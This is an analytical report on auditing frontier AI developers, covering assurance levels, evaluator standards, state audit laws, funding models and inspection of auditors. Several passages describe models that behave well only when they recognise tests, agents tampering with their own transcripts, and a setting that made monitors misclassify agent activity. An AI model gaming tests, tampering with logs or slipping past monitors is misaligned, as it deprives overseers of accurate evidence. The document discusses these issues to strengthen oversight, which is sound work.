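At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, including by repeating some internal tests. Audits at AAL-3 and above are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 would suit something like an arms-control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

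Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They aren't disinterested, since three of the paper's many authors work at METR, although the paper states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The label still seems about right. METR took about ten weeks, saw internal documents and relied heavily on Anthropic's word. For example, it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, even though they mattered to its assessment. A company determined to mislead METR would have had a good chance of succeeding.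 Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

Other work can span two levels. Transluce's planned six weeks at OpenAI match AAL-1, but the past transcripts and safety documents it will read belong to AAL-2. A verifier should therefore assess time and access separately and treat the level as a rough summary. The levels also describe what an audit should catch, but nobody can know whether audits at each level do catch it until someone tests them with deliberately planted faults.

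### Minimum conditions under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped to write it, and Brundage and colleagues describe these main conditions:

- The evaluator gets enough access and resources to do the work.
- It chooses its own methods, including what to measure and what counts as success.
- Its payment doesn't depend on the result.
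- It discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
- Its report identifies the evaluator and states the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

To meet the access condition, SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

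Because the standard is voluntary, for now it mainly makes poor conditions visible. SecureBio still got only four days with GPT-6 Astra, but it disclosed this, so readers knew to expect less from the result. An evaluation can also meet every condition in the standard and still use a bad test.

### Recommendations for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. They chose these partly because they are hard to judge without inside access. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, for example, changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge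 of Anthropic's systems.

Their other recommendations cover how the work should run:

- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer that refuses a request should give a specific reason.
- The work should be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. Developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information.
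- A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious concerns that remain unresolved should go to the board or a similar body.
- The developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt, then report on its progress.

The first recommendation specifies which employee an "employee-like" evaluator should resemble, which the September pledges did not do. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and Transluce, which run for fixed periods, fall well short of the list.

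An embedded team working on these three subjects wouldn't necessarily audit a developer's published results on biology or hacking. Its terms would need to provide for that audit separately and give the team access to the full list of runs. Adding the audit would take little extra work, because the team would already have the devices, clearances and contacts it requires.

### Secrets, delay and cost

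Developers worry that auditors will take trade secrets or information that helps attackers. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators inside a company will see more sensitive material, some of it by accident. They suggest company-owned devices, supervised access and checks on any material that leaves the building. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, similar to the year that certain senior American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by such a rule could pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

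On-site work can be safer than remote testing, which means sending credentials and data over the internet. Companies could also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors, though then no single auditor would see all of it. Another proposal is to let AI systems summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The unreliable summaries in the Hugging Face investigation are a good reason not to base an audit's main conclusion on such summaries.

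Secrecy is a better reason to limit what an auditor publishes than what it reads. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of its sabotage report and let it comment publicly on the difference. METR found the redactions small and justified, and identified the only ones that were material to its assessment. Readers learned from METR that nothing important had been withheld for a bad reason, without seeing the redacted text.

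Developers may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI audit. Charnock and colleagues reply that some exposure is unavoidable for audits to be meaningful. One remedy they mention is a clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication. This would seriously undermine the audits, because developers could quietly leave whenever the findings were bad, and most of the published audits would then be favorable. A developer that withdraws should at least have to let the auditor announce the withdrawal.

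Delay is a more practical problem, because a developer may change its model several times during the months an AAL-2 audit takes. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and leave the fastest changes to automatic monitoring. An audit of old results also needn't delay a release. If an auditor repeated a sample of the tests from a company's last three system cards, verifiers would know better how far to trust the fourth. That wouldn't show whether the new model is dangerous, so waiting for an audit may be worthwhile where the possible harm is severe enough.

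Cost seems a weaker objection, since even $1 million is small compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to take staff off pre-release tests and research to do embedded work. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the developer would save some time, but for the next year or two, evaluators may well run fewer new tests if they do more audits.

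### Models that behave differently when tested

None of these replies helps if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Repeating the test successfully 59 times would then make everyone more confident in a misleading result. METR raised a version of this objection with Anthropic. It thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the problem, because Opus 4 might have learned during training to recognise tests without reasoning about them in words. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were very limited, but that reason is much weaker for the models of late 2026.

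A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. An auditor can reduce this problem by examining records of ordinary use as well as tests. METR also recommended measuring how well a model can tell a test from real use, especially after extra training at that task. If the model can't tell them apart even after that training, its good behaviour in tests is more believable. If it can, the auditor should treat good behaviour in tests as weak evidence, even when repeated tests give the same result.

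A capable model might also interfere with the audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, and agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own transcripts. An auditor should therefore insist on logs from a system that the agents under test can't write to.

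## Who would license, pay and inspect the auditors

An audit that thorough needs someone to decide who is qualified to do it, someone to pay for it and someone to check the auditor's work. American states began writing rules for this in 2026, but each covered only part of it. Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits but doesn't license the auditors. No developer has to hire an auditor under California's rules, although the state will approve and register them.

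### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting on 1 January 2028, the Act requires yearly independent audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York set similar thresholds in their AI safety laws, but neither requires a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

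The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence and have access to people who understand frontier model safety. It can't share a financial interest with the developer. A column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that these are the only qualifications, and that there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. The developer picks and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the audit fee as the only financial tie the bill allows, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

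Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) reads the law as requiring an audit of compliance with only the section on the developer's published safety framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes an audit of substantial compliance with the whole Act, including the developer's internal controls. Under DLA Piper's reading, an auditor wouldn't have to check whether the developer had reported its safety incidents to the state.

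On either reading, much of the audit compares a company's conduct with its own plan. The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. A developer that promises outside evaluation "as appropriate", the wording Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used, could pass the audit with very little outside evaluation. The law also doesn't clearly require the auditor to repeat any safety tests.

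The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials receive only the redacted version, they can't judge what the developer removed any better than the public can.

### California approves auditors

Under California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, the state can designate an auditor as competent to assess AI risks. A designated auditor is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must show and when they lose the designation.

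An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It can't depend on that company for its operations or management. Each year it must send the agency and the Legislature a report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

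The agency can suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or false statements in its audit reports. But the law doesn't require the agency to review past audits for these faults, so it may learn of them only through complaints.

An earlier draft of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. If an approved body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the Legislature's summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

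The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or carries out the audits it covers must be registered. Each auditor gets a unique number, which would partly serve as a source identifier, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. Violations can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

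Legislators weakened one useful rule. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer could therefore write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

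The two states' timetables are also poorly aligned. Illinois developers will need auditors starting on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before California has to open its register. The first Illinois auditors will probably have no official track record anywhere.

### Other laws, bills and promises

Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026, including these:

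| Law or bill | Status | Required audits | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | None | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | None | The same agency registers them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | None; voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs |
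| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | None | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Twice a year, for frontier models | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Twice a year, for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

Connecticut's pilot has IVOs assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives it a reason to volunteer. Ohio's bill would instead let each IVO choose which risks to assess. That could bring in specialists in neglected risks, but a customer who saw only the licence wouldn't know what the IVO had examined.

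The FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments by licensed assessors, which would come closest to combining what Illinois and California have done separately. It would also have CAISI develop standards for the assessments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes when developers need independent assessments (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Developers choose whether to sign the code, so it doesn't make outside evaluation a general legal duty.

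The White House Accord of September 2026 is even weaker. The Associated Press reported that the six companies that signed it agreed to have an external auditor, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. But the accord is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues see it as endorsing the existing system, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

### Four ways to pay

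No source of money is free of pressure on the auditor. The choice is mostly about whom the auditor will want to please.

| Who pays | Incentive removed | Incentive created |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which chooses the auditor | To follow the wishes of donors or politicians | To be lenient and get hired again |
| Philanthropists | To please the developer for its fees | To study the risks that donors care about |
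| Government | To please developers or donors for money | To avoid findings that embarrass the government |
| A pooled levy, with assigned auditors | To compete for a developer's business | To please whoever assigns the work |

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still expect to lose repeat business by reporting a problem, even if this isn't written into any contract. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million for a yearly audit and expects a 90% chance of being rehired after a clean report and a 50% chance after an adverse one. An adverse report then lowers its expected fees next year by $400,000.

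Such pressure has caused problems in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

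Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments that will be needed. Donors can also have stakes in AI companies or strong views about AI risk.

With government money, public officials could run the most sensitive tests themselves. Stein and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to verify. They would leave governance audits, security audits and tests that use a model's ordinary interface mostly to private firms under public oversight. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of staff for this. Public bodies may struggle to match developers' salaries, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome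 a report that slows down one of its leading developers.

### A levy with assigned auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An audit at AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, so even $10 million could pay for several.

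They suggest starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, and having an independent nonprofit run it. A company could still stop contributing after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has this problem. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into the board's trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

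Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would run the fund:

1. Qualified IVOs submit plans for an evaluation.
2. A committee rules out those without the necessary skills, security or staff, and compares costs only among the rest.
3. The developer may object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a different one.
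4. The IVO gets paid as it completes agreed stages of the work. It earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.

The administrator would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. This plan is the closest to the rules that worked in Gujarat, which combined random assignment with independent rechecks.

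This arrangement would give the administrator a great deal of power. Auditors would soon learn what it likes, and if it mainly rewards punctual reports that nobody disputes, they would produce those. Companies would also lobby to keep the fee low, though that seems less harmful than each company being able to pressure its own auditor.

### What the accounting board does

Auditors of American public companies already have an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, examines some of their audits and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies and brokers must fund the board, which is a nonprofit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),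 a federal regulator, oversees its budget.

The PCAOB's fee pays for its inspections of auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying the PCAOB would therefore add a check on lenient AI auditors without removing their reason to be lenient. A system that assigns auditors and pays them from a levy would need a different model.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit so that it could keep pace with the industry, and it could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of existing audits.

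Kalkar and colleagues describe a possible process in which the inspecting body would examine some audits at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments. The body would never evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then be inspecting its own competitors.

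Some evidence suggests that the PCAOB's inspections improve audits. Some governments have refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

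These measures are indirect, since nobody knew the true state of each company's books. Countries that refuse inspections may also differ in other ways. The study also covers a profession with detailed, settled standards. An inspector of AI audits could check today whether an auditor drew its sample at random or disclosed what the developer refused to show. The inspector would find it much harder to judge whether the auditor's elicitation was strong enough.

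### Who inspects the inspectors?

If neither developers nor auditors can be left to check themselves, it isn't obvious why a board of inspectors could be. The board would need an inspector, who would need another, so the chain either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody checks. A sceptic could say that we might as well have let developers check themselves.

The chain of checks can end even if the last checker is no more trustworthy than the others, partly because each check leaves fewer errors for the next one to find. Suppose a developer's results contain 100 errors and each later check catches 80% of those that reach it. The auditor leaves 20 errors and the inspector leaves 4. A third check would leave about 1, so a fourth would hardly be worth paying for.

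That arithmetic assumes that the checkers miss different things. If nobody in the field knows how to detect 10 of the 100 errors, the same checks leave 28 errors, then about 14, then about 11, and adding more inspectors can't get the total below 10. Shared blind spots are therefore a bigger problem than the length of the chain. For AI, an obvious candidate for a shared blind spot is a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

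The arithmetic is also based on each checker reviewing everything, whereas real inspectors check samples and rely on auditors' fear of being caught. Four methods might create that fear, or keep auditors honest in some other way, without giving anyone authority over all the other checkers.

**Random re-audits.** The auditor that stands to lose $400,000 by reporting a problem gains from leniency unless the expected penalty is larger. If another team rechecks a random 20% of audits and always recognises a lenient one, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. If the team recognises only half of the lenient audits, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. That is four years of this auditor's fees, so losing its licence might be enough. But the auditor has to believe the threat, and a regulator with only three or four competent auditors may not dare to ban one.

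Auditors could recheck each other's work, with no inspector above them. Two firms might go easy on each other, but assigning the checks at random reduces that risk if there are many firms. With 40 firms, each has a 1 in 39 chance of being checked by the firm it is checking. With five, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, the chance is 1 in 4, and the same firms would be paired repeatedly.

Journalists, rival auditors, academics and the developer's own staff can check a published audit without official permission. This works well for errors that outsiders can see, but badly for AI audits, because the best evidence is often confidential. California's rule that IVOs keep unredacted text for five years would preserve some evidence for a later investigation, although investigators would need the legal power to demand it.

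**Liability.** An auditor that has to pay for harm caused by its carelessness has a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects it. Insurers can strengthen this incentive, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Koivula and Tlaie trace TÜV, the German inspection organisations, to an association that business owners formed to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from experience, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once and could cost far more than any auditor or insurer could pay.

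The law could also weaken liability on purpose. The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor would face little risk of being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors only if they follow established best practice. That seems a better compromise, because small nonprofits may refuse to do this work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them.

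So the reply to the regress only partly succeeds. Nobody at the end of the chain has to be infallible, or even better at judging AI than the auditors. But all four methods work poorly unless a court or government can order a re-audit, enforce a penalty or compel a company to hand over records.

The questions become easier further up the chain, which makes this less troubling than it sounds. Most experts may be unable to judge whether a model is safe, but an inspector can check records to see whether an auditor tested the version it claimed to test, and a newspaper could check whether the inspector really picked audits at random, if the draw was public. The PCAOB answers to the SEC, which answers to Congress and the courts, though few legislators or judges could audit a bank. The risk is that inspectors settle for the easy questions and confirm only that everyone followed the procedure for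 a bad test.

### The case against licensing

Licensing determines who may audit AI companies, so the companies have a strong incentive to influence it. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they will also help write the criteria for their employers' auditors. Capture can also happen without lobbying. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff share so many social ties and assumptions about risk that they could form an ideological "monoculture". Licensing evaluators from this group would give official backing to its assumptions.

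Kalkar and colleagues want to reduce the risk of capture by separating the bodies that write the standards, approve the auditors and pay them. They would also approve an IVO only for particular kinds of work and fund new entrants. These measures are sensible, but most of the institutions involved don't exist yet. Leaving auditors unlicensed wouldn't prevent capture either, since developers already choose most of their evaluators.

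Political pressure is a harder problem. An attorney general or a commerce secretary who can withdraw a licence could use that power against an auditor with inconvenient findings. The licensing body could be outside government, like ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. That would protect it from politicians but leave it more exposed to pressure from the industry. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help in both cases. Several licensing bodies would be harder to pressure than one, which is a reason to worry that the Great American AI Act would override some state laws.

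The shortage of experts could undermine even a well-run scheme. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected to the Illinois bill because there were no standards or certified auditors for such work, according to the blog anintent. NetChoice has an interest in avoiding audits, but it was right about the shortage. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Guaranteed demand for auditors is probably the quickest way to get people trained, but it may also attract firms that know auditing and little about AI. California exempts licensed accountants from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. Accountants can tell whether a company followed its own procedures, but they will need help to judge whether a red team tried hard enough.

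Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that the rules concentrate on catastrophes, as the Illinois audits and both federal proposals do. By their account, a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most organisations that use AI have other worries. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and an audit of its potential for hacking won't show whether it rejects good candidates. Two of the paper's authors run a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in this argument.

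The objection is a good reason to have more than one kind of audit, but a weaker reason to change the Illinois one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and outsiders can't examine their internal safeguards unless someone compels the companies to give them access. An employer or a school can test a hiring tool or a tutoring program in its own setting, though it may need information from the developer to do this well. The two kinds of audit also need different expertise, so assigning an expert in employment discrimination to audit hiring software doesn't take anyone away from biosecurity work.
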